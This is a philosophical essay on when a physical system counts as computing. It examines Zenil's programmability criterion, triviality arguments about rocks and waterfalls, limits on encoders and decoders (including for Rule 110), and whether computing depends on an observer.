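Some researchers look for useful computing in the cell as it is. Goñi-Moreno (2024), in *Biocomputation*, argues that programming cells to perform logic functions uses only part of what living systems can do. Ratwatte and colleagues (2025), in *Bacterial Gene Regulatory Neural Network as a Biocomputing Library of Mathematical Solvers*, treat bacterial gene regulation as a neural network and a collection of ready-made solvers. To use a solver found in a bacterium's existing gene regulation, a researcher chooses the inputs and decides how to read the outputs, but does not have to change the cell.

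### Brains

Zenil puts the human brain beside the laptop because people can reprogram both, though in different ways. People are also programmable in the ordinary sense. Zenil quotes Piccinini's remark that one can instruct a person to knit or play the piano in many different ways. But this depends on understanding instructions, and cats can't be instructed this way, yet scientists who describe vision as computing include cats' vision as well as people's. A cat's brain does meet the criterion in the wide sense, because it responds to what the cat sees. The cat's stomach also responds to what the cat eats, so the wide sense doesn't distinguish the brain from the stomach.

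Noise would complicate measuring ℂ for a brain. An automaton started twice from the same row produces the same record, but recordings of a brain differ even when the person sees the same picture twice. Zenil's formula counts every difference between records as an effect of the inputs, so a noisy system could score above zero even if its inputs had no effect. To correct for this, an experimenter would need to repeat each input and subtract the variation that occurs anyway, but the formula doesn't include this step.

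### The universe

In 2012 Zenil wrote that one can treat the universe as a computer with the maximal ℂ, since it contains all possible computers. He mentioned the objection that nothing outside the universe could stimulate it, but left it for another paper. In that paper, published in 2013, he accepted the objection and said that the question whether the universe computes makes no sense, because nothing is outside it to supply an input or read the output.

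The 2012 argument assumes that a system is at least as programmable as the computers inside it, provided that it doesn't restrict them. Zenil's example is a server room, whose owners can sell its combined power as if it were one machine. But customers reach the servers through a network. If someone sealed the room and cut the cables, it would respond to outsiders about as much as a rock does, whatever was running inside. The universe has no such connection to anything outside it, so the computers in it don't make the whole programmable. It also need not contain every possible computer.

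The formula for ℂ supports the later answer. The universe has one history, so the number of inputs n is 1, and the formula, which divides by n − 1, becomes zero divided by zero. ℂ is therefore undefined for the universe, whereas it is zero for a rock.

If we also consider how the universe could have begun differently, then on the counterfactual account a deterministic universe would compute the function that takes each possible initial state to its later state. Campbell and Yang say their argument does not extend to systems whose laws leave the outcome open, so the answer for our universe would depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

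Lloyd suggests that random quantum fluctuations program the universe, and that this explains why it is complex. Zenil replies that simple programs can generate structure without such fluctuations. By Zenil's criterion, the fluctuations could not program the universe anyway, since they happen inside it and nobody controls them.

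## Is the computing done by the system or by the encoding?

Putnam and Searle treated rocks and walls as computers by attaching labels to their states. Programmability seems to rule this out, because it requires the labels to fit cases that nobody had seen when choosing them. The rock whose temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3 stood for 0, 1, 0, 1 may go through T, T+1, T+1 and T if the next morning is cloudy. With the same labels, that gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which no longer matches the alternating machine. Nor can anyone use the rock to find out what a different machine would have done. A pocket calculator passes both tests, because its owner can fix in advance what the keys and the display mean, enter a sum that nobody has tried before, and still get the right answer.

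But somebody has to turn the problem into a physical input and the physical output into an answer. If enough of the computing happens in those translations, a rock can pass the same tests as the calculator.

### What programmability adds to Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that the physical states in Putnam's argument are arbitrary collections, such as "in stage 1 or 3 or 5 or 7", and that the labels do not cover transitions that never took place.

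Covering such transitions is easier than it looks. Strap a watch to the rock and add a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Now take a machine with four states that goes from A to B, from B to C, from C to C, and from D to B. These labels match it:

| Minute on the watch | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | D |
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | C | C |
| 3 | C | C |

If the dial stays at 1, the machine never visits D, but the labels still correctly specify what would have followed D. Chalmers showed that any system with a clock and a dial of this kind implements every finite automaton that takes no input. He concluded that an account of implementation should use automata whose states have several parts, and should match each part with a separate part of the physical system.

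Programmability blocks the trick in another way, by requiring the system to behave differently when its input changes. Turning the dial changes the labels but not how the watch runs. Programmability also requires that somebody can bring the other cases about, whereas Chalmers's requirement extends to cases that nobody could arrange, such as Campbell and Yang's planets moved by God's hand. But programmability doesn't require any particular inner structure, so a machine that looks up every answer in a table can satisfy it.

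Mark Bishop thinks that what a system would have done with other inputs should not matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which every open system implements, over a limited time, the trace of an automaton executing a program. A trace records a single run, which leaves no inputs to vary, so programmability does not refute this claim. Bishop's target is the view that mental states are states of a running program, and it would be strange if what a person felt now depended on inputs that never arrived. The objection has less force against an account of computing, because people who use a calculator need it to work for more than one sum.

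### An automaton that tells odd from even

Zenil borrows from Wolfram an elementary automaton that seems to do arithmetic. Under Rule 132, a black cell stays black only if its two neighbours have the same colour, and a white cell always stays white. A block of black cells therefore loses one cell from each end at every step:

```
          5 black cells    4 black cells
step 0    □■■■■■□          □■■■■□
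step 1    □□■■■□□          □□■■□□
step 2    □□□■□□□          □□□□□□
step 3    □□□■□□□          □□□□□□
```

Five cells shrink to three and then to one, which stays black because both its neighbours are white. Four shrink to two and then to none. For any number n, one black cell remains if n is odd and none if n is even, so the rule finds the remainder when n is divided by 2.

Suppose a different encoder works out whether n is odd, then writes a single black cell if it is and leaves the row white if it is even. Rule 132 still ends with the right answer for every number, but only by leaving the row unchanged. Rule 204, which leaves every row unchanged, would serve as well. So would a rock, if the encoder made a chalk mark on it for odd numbers and left it bare for even ones. Unlike the rock in the sun, this one gives correct answers for numbers that nobody has tried yet, under labels fixed in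 advance. It meets Chalmers's requirement about cases that did not occur, and people can change whether it is marked by choosing a different number.

Whether an encoder that writes n black cells leaves any useful work to Rule 132 depends on how the number arrives. If someone receives it in ordinary notation, as 1,000,001, they can see from the last digit that it is odd. Writing out a million and one black cells takes far more work than answering the question, so Rule 132 does nothing useful for them. If the number arrives as a heap of pebbles, a person can lay down one black cell for each pebble without counting. To find the parity unaided, they would have to keep track of whether the number so far was odd or even. Rule 132 does useful work here because they no longer have to keep track, and only need to look for a black cell at the end.

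### Zenil's comparison with compilers

Zenil's test has two encoders, one between the questions and the system, and the other between the system and the compression program. He asks whether they might add or remove complexity. He answers that they perform only a "weak translation", like compilers that turn one programming language into another, and that simple encoders always seem possible. He grants that questions about their role remain legitimate.

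Comparing encoders to compilers offers little reassurance that the system does the computing, because compilers can do some of it themselves. When a programmer writes 7 + 5, many compilers do the addition while translating and put 12 in the finished program. If all the data are available, a compiler can in principle run the whole program and leave only an instruction to print the result. This usually doesn't happen because the data arrive after the compiler has finished. The encoder in Zenil's test isn't limited in this way, since it receives the input before the system does.

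The coefficient ℂ rules out the rock with the chalk mark, because a still picture of a marked rock compresses about as well as one of a bare rock. It does not rule out a film projector. Suppose an experimenter runs a laptop on each input, films the screen, and loads the film into the projector. The projector then shows exactly what the laptop showed, so their outputs have the same compressed lengths and the two machines have the same ℂ. Changing the film changes the projector's behaviour completely, and the phrase "by any means" allows this change. By Zenil's test the projector, which only moves pictures past a lamp, is as programmable as the laptop.

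Zenil had described a way to avoid this in the 2012 paper, where he discusses Klaus Sutner's model of a physical object and its observer as a pair of coupled automata. Sutner limits the observer's computing power, so that the observer can interpret the object's behaviour as a computation without carrying out that computation. Zenil's compression program also has limited resources, but he sets no limit on the encoders, which are separate from it.

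### Playing chess with a waterfall

Computer scientists have a theory of how much computing a translation may do. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies it to a version of the triviality argument that uses a waterfall. Suppose the laws of physics never take two different starting states to the same end state. Pick four starting states of the waterfall and label them 1 to 4. To make the waterfall compute the function that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2, label the corresponding end states 3, 1, 4 and 2. The same method works for any number of states and any way of reordering them, including a reordering that represents a chess program.

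The reply that defeated Putnam's argument about the rock does not defeat this one. The labels stay fixed and cover every chosen starting state, so the end state has the right label whichever of those states the water starts in. If people could set the waterfall's starting state, they could even program it.

Aaronson points out that somebody who tried to play chess with a waterfall would need an efficient method for turning a position into a state of the waterfall, and another for reading a good move from the state in which it ends up. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these methods would solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that does not, with similar time and memory requirements. He does not prove this, since a proof would depend on the physics of waterfalls and on how their states are written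 as strings of digits. But the conjecture gives a test that does not depend on anyone's interpretation: whether removing the physical system makes the task harder, as removing a laptop's processor does.

Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem should count as one of the hardest if a machine given answers to it could solve every other problem in P. But if that machine may itself use polynomial time, it can solve the other problems without those answers, so every problem in P would qualify. Theorists therefore restrict the machine, for example to a working memory of about log n bits for an input of length n. For an input of a million symbols, that is about twenty bits, or a small multiple of it.

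Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translations between them are too weak to solve either problem. He adds that every computational problem includes a choice of notation. Factoring a number is hard in general, but it would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as products of their prime factors. A numeral and a heap of pebbles likewise represent the same number in different notations.

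### When one system emulates another

The translations that Aaronson discusses start from a known problem. For a cell or a river, nobody knows which problem to start from, and Wolpert and Korbel build their account around that difference. In a constructed computer, an engineer chose the decoding beforehand and designed the device to fit it, whereas in a non-constructed computer, scientists have to infer or impose one. The line between the two is blurred, because someone can construct a computer by modifying a natural turbulent flow so that it performs a chosen computation.

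They define emulation for both kinds. Let f describe how the physical system changes between times t and t′, and let g describe how the computing machine changes. The physical system emulates the machine if there is an encoding φ that assigns to each machine state y a set of physical states, with no overlap between the sets, so that

f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

A physical system emulates a machine when every physical state that stands for a machine state y develops into one that stands for whatever y becomes. The cellular automaton Rule 132 is a simple example. Suppose the machine's states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it subtracts 2 at each step until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. Let φ(5) be the set of all rows with a single block of five black cells, wherever the block lies. One step of Rule 132 turns each of these rows into one with a block of three, which belongs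 to φ(3). Rule 132 therefore emulates the machine that subtracts 2.

The encoder that finds the parity first fails this definition because it gives 5 and 7 the same row, and the sets for different numbers must not overlap. The film projector satisfies it. Let φ(y) be the film that begins with a picture of y and shows everything that follows. After one frame, the remaining film is φ of the machine's next state.

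Wolpert and Korbel write that people almost always assume, without saying so, that no substantial computation is hidden in the encoding or decoding. To enforce this assumption, they suggest limiting the time or memory a Turing machine would need to carry them out, for example to polynomial time. Anyone using the system would need such a limit anyway, since otherwise they could not prepare its starting state in reasonable time.

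A polynomial limit on the encoder excludes the film of a very long computation, but the encoder can still prepare the whole film of any computation that takes polynomial time, such as sorting a list. This is Aaronson's difficulty about P again. Wolpert and Korbel worry instead that the limit is too strict for machines that do more than polynomial-time work. They suggest letting the encoding be as powerful as the machine g, provided that the encoding can be converted into an input for g in polynomial time. This loosens the limit too far, because an encoder that uses g to compute the final answer meets the condition. The physical system then only has to hold the answer, which is one of the cases they set out to exclude.

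They also prove that many systems perform infinitely many computations, depending on the decoding. A system that can act as a universal machine has, for every program p and input x on which p halts, a starting state from which it reaches a state that stands for p(x). Suppose we consider only the starting states that encode one particular program, say one that doubles numbers, together with some input, and read the end states as before. Under this reading, the system doubles numbers. Since there are infinitely many programs, there are infinitely many such readings.

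This is much less alarming than Putnam's conclusion, though it sounds similar. Each reading uses different starting states, and choosing the states that encode the doubling program amounts to loading that program. The proof describes what it is for a system to be programmable, and it gives no reason to think that a laptop playing chess is also sorting a list. However, Wolpert and Korbel also hold that one can identify many computations with systems that are not universal. Shagrir makes a related point in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, arguing that Chalmers's theory lets one system implement several automata at the same time. Wolpert and Korbel accept this multiplicity and ask for the set of all machines that a system emulates, so anyone who wants a single answer needs a further reason to prefer one member of the set.

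When a fluid is used to compute, part of the computation can fall to the user. Mathematicians have constructed idealised flows in which a particle enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine halts. Wolpert and Korbel point out that such a flow gives only a yes-or-no answer. To learn what the machine printed, a user would have to guess the output, encode the guess in the particle's starting point, and repeat this for one guess after another. A second system would have to keep track of the guesses, and the construction doesn't include one.

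### What it costs to read Rule 110

Rule 110 is the best example of a computer that nobody designed, but it needs an elaborate starting row. Whether it computes therefore depends on how much of the computing happens in preparing that row. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) measured this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. Their main result is that a cellular automaton can be universal without being able to support patterns that copy themselves. To prove it, they needed an exact definition of a universal automaton, and they found that earlier definitions counted automata that do almost nothing as universal.

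Cotler and colleagues give two examples. One automaton keeps its input unchanged and adds a 1 to a tally at every step. The decoder counts the 1s and runs a universal Turing machine for that many steps. The other automaton only shifts its row one cell to the left. The encoder has already written every step of the universal machine's run along the row, so the decoder reads the steps one by one as the row shifts. If the encoder and decoder can be arbitrarily complex, both automata are universal. Cotler and colleagues call crediting the automata with this computation computational misattribution. To rule it out, they require the encoder and decoder to be simpler than the computation credited to the system.

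Their formal definition requires each translation to finish within a time set by some computable function of the amount of data on the Turing machine's tape. Both examples break this limit. The tally keeps growing even while the tape holds only a few symbols, so the time needed to read it eventually exceeds any such limit, and the encoder that writes out every step of an endless run never finishes. But the limit can still be large enough to allow an encoder that multiplies two numbers before passing them to the system. It is a good safeguard for claims that a system is universal, because no computable time limit is long enough for everything a universal machine can do. A claim that a system multiplies needs a tighter limit.

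Rule 110 passes this test because preparing its initial row takes little computing. Cotler and colleagues follow a chain of translations from a Turing machine to a variant whose head moves only clockwise round a circular tape, then to a cyclic tag system, and then to Rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods had already shown that this route needs only polynomially more steps than the original machine, whereas Cook's route through ordinary tag systems could take exponentially more. The last encoder replaces each symbol with a fixed pattern of cells, so its running time is proportional to the length of the string. The pattern that repeats for ever on the right encodes the rules of one universal tag system. The pattern that repeats on the left supplies structures that collide with travelling symbols and fix them in place. Both patterns stay the same whichever program the user runs, so only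 a finite part of the infinite row depends on the program.

Reading the row takes more work. Cook had not specified when to read it or how to recover the whole string, but Cotler and colleagues specify both. Some symbols may still be moving when the decoder reads the row, so it copies a finite stretch and runs Rule 110 on the copy until they settle. This takes time proportional to the square of the string's length. A separate procedure calculates how long to wait before each reading. It also runs Rule 110 on a copy, stopping when the next structure that will trigger a deletion is within 300 cells of the data.

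Rule 110 does the long computation, even though this decoder duplicates some of its work by running Rule 110 to read Rule 110. Such a decoder looks like a case of the misattribution that the definition is meant to exclude, and if one used the waiting procedure at every stage, the copies would repeat the whole computation. But a person watching the row could skip the forecast and wait for the structure to arrive. To tell whether the Turing machine halts, Cook's 2009 test needs only a search for one sequence of 14 cells.

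The stricter notion in the same paper, global universality, allows only translations that treat each small region of the row in the same way. Riedel and Zenil used block translations of this kind in 2015. An encoder that doubles each cell computes nothing about the row as a whole, so when Rule 94 emulates Rule 90, the computation can't be credited to the encoder. Finding suitable blocks took a long search, but one search is enough because the same blocks work for every row. Zenil's later experiments thus have a safeguard that his reply about compilers lacks. A limit on translation also sensibly lets a Rule 110 disguised to look random count as computing, since undoing the disguise takes one operation per cell.

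### Matching the information

Limits on time and memory apply to the person or machine doing the translating. *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, by Anderson and Piccinini, starts from the mapping account, which Putnam's argument seemed to refute. Their book, *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), restricts the labels by physical means. Their robust mapping account is the best developed form of the mapping account. Its key requirement is that the changing physical states carry neither more nor less information about the computation than the computational states they stand for.

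The requirement rules out the warming rock. Under one set of labels, the rock at T+2 and the rock at T+3 both stood for C, the state in which the second machine stays once it gets there. Someone who knows that the rock is at T+2 can tell that the machine has just arrived from B, which they couldn't tell from knowing only that it is in C, so the rock carries more information about the run than the machine's states do. The chalk mark fails because it carries less information than the input to the calculation did. It shows that the number was odd but not whether it was 5 or 7, so at most it stores one digit.

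The waterfall is harder to exclude. Its labels match starting states and end states one to one, so an observer can learn as much about the run from the label 3 on an end state as from the state itself. The information requirement alone doesn't forbid these labels, however much work it took to choose them. Anderson and Piccinini combine it with other constraints, but a limit like Aaronson's on the work of labelling addresses the difficulty directly. Neither kind of restriction requires the system to be programmable, and a fixed adder can satisfy both.

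The account is less settled for natural systems. A commentary on The Brains Blog praises its careful treatment of artefacts but objects that, for biological computation, the robust mapping account "fades from view" and Piccinini's mechanistic account takes over. *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out* questions the theory's requirement that computing be medium-independent, arguing that medium-independent properties exist at every scale and have no special role. If the commentary is right, the information requirement hasn't yet replaced talk of functions in cells and brains, where no engineer chose the code and where Zenil most wants a criterion.

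## Does computing depend on an observer?

Engineers choose the code that a calculator uses, so somebody can say what its states stand for, but nobody chose a code for a cell or a river. Zenil concludes that whether a system computes depends partly on who is observing it, for laptops as well as rivers, and he calls computation "intrinsically user/observer oriented" in both practice and theory. By contrast, the first of Piccinini's six requirements is that what a system computes should be a matter of fact.

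### Reasons on each side

Piccinini points out that engineers find out which computation a machine performs by testing it and examining its parts, much as they would find out how much weight a bridge can bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people pay more for a computer that can compute more, which would be odd if its power were a matter of interpretation. The computational theory of cognition also requires facts about computing that don't depend on an observer, since it holds that a mind's computations cause its behaviour. If a cat's brain computed only because a scientist described it that way, its computing could hardly explain how cats caught mice before there were scientists.

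On the other side, Schweizer and Jablonski (2013), in *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, start from Putnam's and Searle's arguments and conclude that carrying out a procedure is never an intrinsic property of a physical system, only one that observers ascribe to it. Zenil denies that a rock computes everything, so he can't rely on their argument and gives arguments of his own.

One reason to think computing depends on an observer is that people program machines for a purpose. But Zenil grants that intention isn't essential to computing, and a purpose may explain why someone loaded a program without affecting what the machine does afterwards.

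Zenil also argues from compression. The value of ℂ varies with the compression program, and he thinks that any account of behaviour has to be relative to an observer or a machine. But depending on a program is different from depending on an observer, because anybody who runs gzip on the same file gets the same length, whatever they believe or want. Once somebody has chosen a program, the value of ℂ is a fact. Zenil seems to accept this in his 2012 paper, where he mentions the "objective value" of ℂ. The choice of program matters more than a choice between feet and metres, because two compression programs may rank the same systems in different orders.

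### Waiting for a machine to halt

Zenil's most ambitious argument starts from the halting problem. For some machines, the only way to find out whether they halt is to run them, and an observer has to decide when to stop waiting. Zenil infers that both whether a machine halts and whether a system will ever reach a given configuration are relative to the observer.

Suppose a machine will halt at step 1,000,000. An observer who stops watching after 1,000 steps doesn't know whether it will halt, and a guess that it never halts would be false. An observer who waits to the end sees it halt, but it would have halted at the same step with nobody watching.

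The halting theorem shows that every proposed method for deciding whether machines halt gives a wrong answer, or none, for some machine. This assumes that there are right answers, since no answer could be wrong if halting depended on who was asking. It is also sometimes possible to prove that a machine never halts without waiting to see. Turing's machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately has four states that follow one another in a cycle, so its table is enough to prove that it never halts.

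A better argument is Zenil's point that any halting state we assigned to a river would be arbitrary. Two people who choose different end states will disagree about when the river finished, and neither will be mistaken. This would be true even if someone could solve the halting problem, so the argument doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

### One gate, two functions

Labels raise a similar difficulty in ordinary electronics. Wiggershaus, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, describes a gate that puts out 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts:

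| Input A | Input B | Output | Reading 5 V as "true" | Reading 5 V as "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The gate computes AND under one reading and OR under the other. Leupold contrasts two views of such cases. On one view, two observers attach different meanings to the same process, so what it computes is relative to them.

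The observers do agree about the voltages, however. Piccinini can say that the gate's parts respond similarly to similar voltages whatever anyone calls them. This fixes the pattern in the first three columns, but not which voltage means "true". That question doesn't arise for Zenil's criterion, because swapping all the 0s and 1s in a record hardly changes its compressed length. On this point his account depends less on the observer than many rival accounts do.

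### Sutner's observer

Zenil takes support from Klaus Sutner, who holds that a physical system isn't intrinsically a computer and that someone has to interpret its features as a computation. Sutner (2009), in *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*, turns this observer into a mathematical object. In his model a simple machine τ rewrites a row of symbols X over and over. It has a fixed, finite memory, so one pass along the row can't conceal a long calculation. Cellular automata such as Rule 110 work in this way. The observer ρ is another device with fixed memory. It reads each row and copies out part of it, perhaps with small changes. If X_t is the row after t passes, the observer collects

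O_ρ = {ρ(X₀), ρ(X₁), ρ(X₂), …}.

Such a reader could search a row for the 14-cell sequence in Cook's halting test, because it only has to remember how much of the sequence it has just matched.

Sutner limits the observer's memory for the same reason that others limit encoders. Suppose the machine does nothing but add a zero to its row at each step. A powerful observer could use the row's length as a clock and run any calculation itself, so this trivial process would appear to compute something as hard as the halting problem.

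In this model, different observers can also extract different things from one process. Some undecidable problems are easier than the halting problem, in the sense that knowing all their answers wouldn't be enough to solve it. Sutner examines a standard construction that generates a set S of this intermediate difficulty with the help of a second set A. An observer who copies out only S gets an intermediate problem, while one who copies out both sets gets a problem as hard as the halting problem.

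Sutner calls a process "complete" if at least one permitted observer can extract something that hard, so this process is complete, not intermediate. His classification refers to observers but doesn't depend on any particular one, because it covers every observer with fixed memory, whether or not anyone builds it. Whether a process is complete is a mathematical fact.

An observer with fixed memory can still contribute significantly to a computation. In *computing by observing*, the result is a record of everything a system does. *Complexity through the Observation of Simple Systems* (2009) applies this approach to restricted context-free grammars, which rewrite one symbol at a time and can't do everything a Turing machine can. Combined with an observer that has fixed memory, they can. Neither part could do this alone, so it would be arbitrary to credit the whole computation to either the grammar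 or the observer.

### Computing as use

In *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), Dominic Horsman, Susan Stepney, Rob Wagner and Viv Kendon give the observer a different role. Their account, abstraction/representation theory, begins with how physicists use mathematics. Physicists represent an object by an equation or a set of numbers, calculate what should happen, let the object change, and represent the result. If the calculated and observed results agree within some tolerance ε, the theory is good enough for the purpose.

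Someone using a computer relies on the same agreement but starts from the abstract side. To add 01 and 10 in binary, the user encodes them as voltages, lets the circuit run and decodes the result:

```
abstract     01, 10    . . . addition . . .>    11
               |                                ^
             encode                           decode
               v                                |
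physical     voltages  ----- circuit ----->  voltages
```

The user takes the physical route and never works out the dotted step, because tests of the circuit have given enough confidence that both routes lead to the same answer. On this theory, physical computing is the use of a physical system to find out how an abstract calculation would end. A falling stone therefore does not compute the strength of gravity, because people choose the calculation after they have seen the stone's final state and so do not use the stone to predict anything. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) accordingly defines a computer as a device described by a good theory, together with ways of encoding and decoding.

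Something must do the encoding and decoding, and the theory calls it the computational entity. It need not be human or conscious. Horsman and colleagues insist that its presence is an objective fact. Anyone watching a student with a calculator can test whether the student is putting a problem in and reading an answer out. If a cat walking across a keyboard happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, the cat isn't solving the equation, because it can't encode one. People can also be part of the computer without being its users. Players of an online game may sort the genes of ash trees without knowing it, and the users are then the scientists who set up the game.

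This makes computing depend on having a user, though not on anyone's opinion, so a machine stops computing when its user disappears. Horsman and colleagues compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which communicated nothing while nobody could read them, although they kept the capacity to. If a payroll program runs overnight and the accountant reads the results at nine in the morning, the machine was computing at midnight. If the building burns down at eight, before anyone reads them, it apparently wasn't, although its circuits did exactly the same things. Zenil's criterion handles this case better, because a machine remains programmable when nobody is using it.

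Under the theory, computing also requires confidence that the two routes agree. Only people can have that confidence, so whether a system computes depends on what they know. If engineers had tested one of two identical circuits and knew nothing of the other, only the tested circuit would compute.

In *When does a control system compute?* (2026), three of the four, with Tim Clarke, extended the notion of a user to machines. They discuss the centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When it speeds up, the balls rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had used the governor as an example of regulation without computing, to suggest that minds might work similarly. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues reply that the height of a collar on the governor represents the engine's speed and that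 the engine is the user, acting on behalf of the engineer who designed it. They conclude that every control system computes.

In their view, an ordinary toaster doesn't compute while toasting, because its timer doesn't depend on how brown the bread is. Under Zenil's broad sense of programming, both devices qualify to some degree, since turning the toaster's dial changes what it does. But if a steam engine can count as a user, requiring a user excludes much less than it seemed to in the example of the student and the calculator.

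Wiggershaus limits his account to human agents. He argues that a physical object has no single structure for a computation to match until people describe it. He relies on the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection that, given enough objects, one can always find relations among them that fit any chosen structure. The trick with the rock's temperatures is one example. People describing the gate first decide to consider three voltages and ignore its heat and colour. They then treat the voltages only as "true" or "false". On this view, the gate computes because people use it as a tool for reasoning.

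Newman's objection shows that arbitrary relations are always available, but not that all relations are equally good. People discovered by experiment that the voltages at the gate's inputs control its output and that the gate's colour doesn't, so their description selects a pattern that was already there.

### Computing as modelling

Shagrir holds that computing is a kind of modelling, in which the relation between a system's inputs and outputs has the same form as a relation in the part of the world it represents. One of his examples is a network of nerve cells that helps hold the eyes still. It receives signals for the speed of the eyes and produces signals for their position. Position is the sum of speed over time, so eyes that turn at 10 degrees per second for a fifth of a second end up 2 degrees further round. The network adds up its incoming signals in the same way, so its activity models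 the eyes.

Content can also settle what the ambiguous gate computes. If 5 volts represents an open door, and the output represents both doors being open, the gate computes AND. An observer might still have to supply the content for a gate on a workbench. It is harder to see why anyone would have to supply it for the nerve cells, because their activity tracks the animal's eyes whether or not a scientist records it. Piccinini's computer that sorts meaningless strings is still a problem for this view.

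### Computing wrongly

Any account based on behaviour alone has difficulty with error. The adder whose carries arrived too late gave 2 for 7 + 5. One can say that it added badly, or that it correctly computed some other function whose value for 7 and 5 is 2. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, and ℂ doesn't distinguish them.

Zenil answers that a system can miscompute only relative to an observer. He accepts a weak kind of miscomputation, in which a process doesn't go as an observer expects, and he thinks it is very common in nature.

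What people expect of a device is the wrong standard for judging whether it has gone wrong, however. If someone believes that 7 × 8 is 54 and the calculator shows 56, the calculator hasn't made a mistake. And a calculator that somebody dropped in the bath still seems broken when it's in a drawer and nobody expects anything of it. There are at least three other standards.

A device's regular behaviour provides a standard for identifying errors. If a calculator gives 12 for 7 + 5 a million times and 13 once, the 13 is a departure from its regular behaviour, and this is a fact about the calculator. Blanco's group could use this standard, since their criterion requires a system to produce the right behaviour for each program systematically. But the standard can't identify an error that occurs every time.

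Such an error occurred in the Pentium processor that Intel sold in the early 1990s. Every chip gave the same wrong answers to some divisions. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Nothing in the chip had broken. Horsman and colleagues describe the fault as a software bug frozen into the hardware. The chips were wrong because Intel had designed and sold them to divide. Wiggershaus likewise explains correctness by comparing what a device does with its designers' specification. He also reports Giuseppe Primiero's proposal to judge each level of a system separately. By that method, a Pentium could match its circuit diagram and still get arithmetic wrong.

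Living things provide a standard for working correctly that no designer set. If the network that holds the eyes in position loses its stored signal, the eyes drift back towards the centre, and the animal can't keep looking at what it wants to see. On Piccinini's account, holding the eyes in position is the network's function, and the network can fail at it even if nobody notices.

Soap films fit Zenil's answer much better. People sometimes use a film stretched between pins to look for the shortest network of lines that connects the pins. The film can settle into a longer network, which gives the user a wrong answer. But the film has no designer or goals and has only followed the laws of physics, so if anything is wrong, it is the user's simple theory of soap films. Astronomers likewise blame their prediction when a planet strays from it, whereas people who get a wrong sum blame the calculator.

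### Programmable as food is edible

A property can be both relative and objective, though much of the dispute treats the two as opposites. Grass is edible for cows but not for people. Bitter cassava is edible for people who know how to prepare it but can fatally poison people who don't. Edibility depends on the eater but not on anyone's opinion, so people can be wrong about it.

One can treat programmability in the same way. Let S be a system, A a group of agents, M the means they have, and B a set of behaviours. S is programmable by A, with means M, for B, if for every behaviour in B the agents can choose an input within M that reliably makes S produce it. The answer can change with the agents while the system stays the same:

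| System | Agents and their means | Behaviours wanted | Programmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Its owner, with a keyboard | Playing chess, sorting a list | Yes |
| Laptop | A thief without the password | The same | No |
| Encryption chip | Someone with the key | Putting out any chosen page | Yes |
| Encryption chip | Someone without the key | The same | No |
| Human kidney cell | A genetics laboratory | Several logic functions | Yes |
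| Human kidney cell | A cook with a kitchen | The same | No |

Someone with the key can control the encryption chip despite its low ℂ. They decrypt the page they want the chip to output and feed in the result, which the chip encrypts back into that page.

Whoever asks the question chooses A, M and B, but the answer is a fact that they can get wrong. Zenil's observer fits this scheme without making computing subjective, because the observer can state the chosen compression program, list of inputs, length of runs and threshold δ, and anyone who makes the same choices will get the same result. The scheme also replaces "by any means", which could have made even sand programmable, with a specified set of means. A kidney cell in 1900 was already programmable by anyone with a modern laboratory, although no such person existed yet, just as cassava was edible for skilled cooks before there were any.

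Horsman and colleagues come close to this position when they say that the presence of a user is an objective fact. But they require an actual user, whereas programmability requires only that agents of a certain kind would succeed if they tried.

Piccinini requires that computation be a matter of fact and that it explain what a system does. Treating programmability as a relation meets the first requirement but not the second. When a cat judges a jump, the process between its eyes and its legs would be the same even if nobody could, by any means, make its brain do anything else. Piccinini could therefore agree that programmability is a matter of fact and still deny that computing consists in it.
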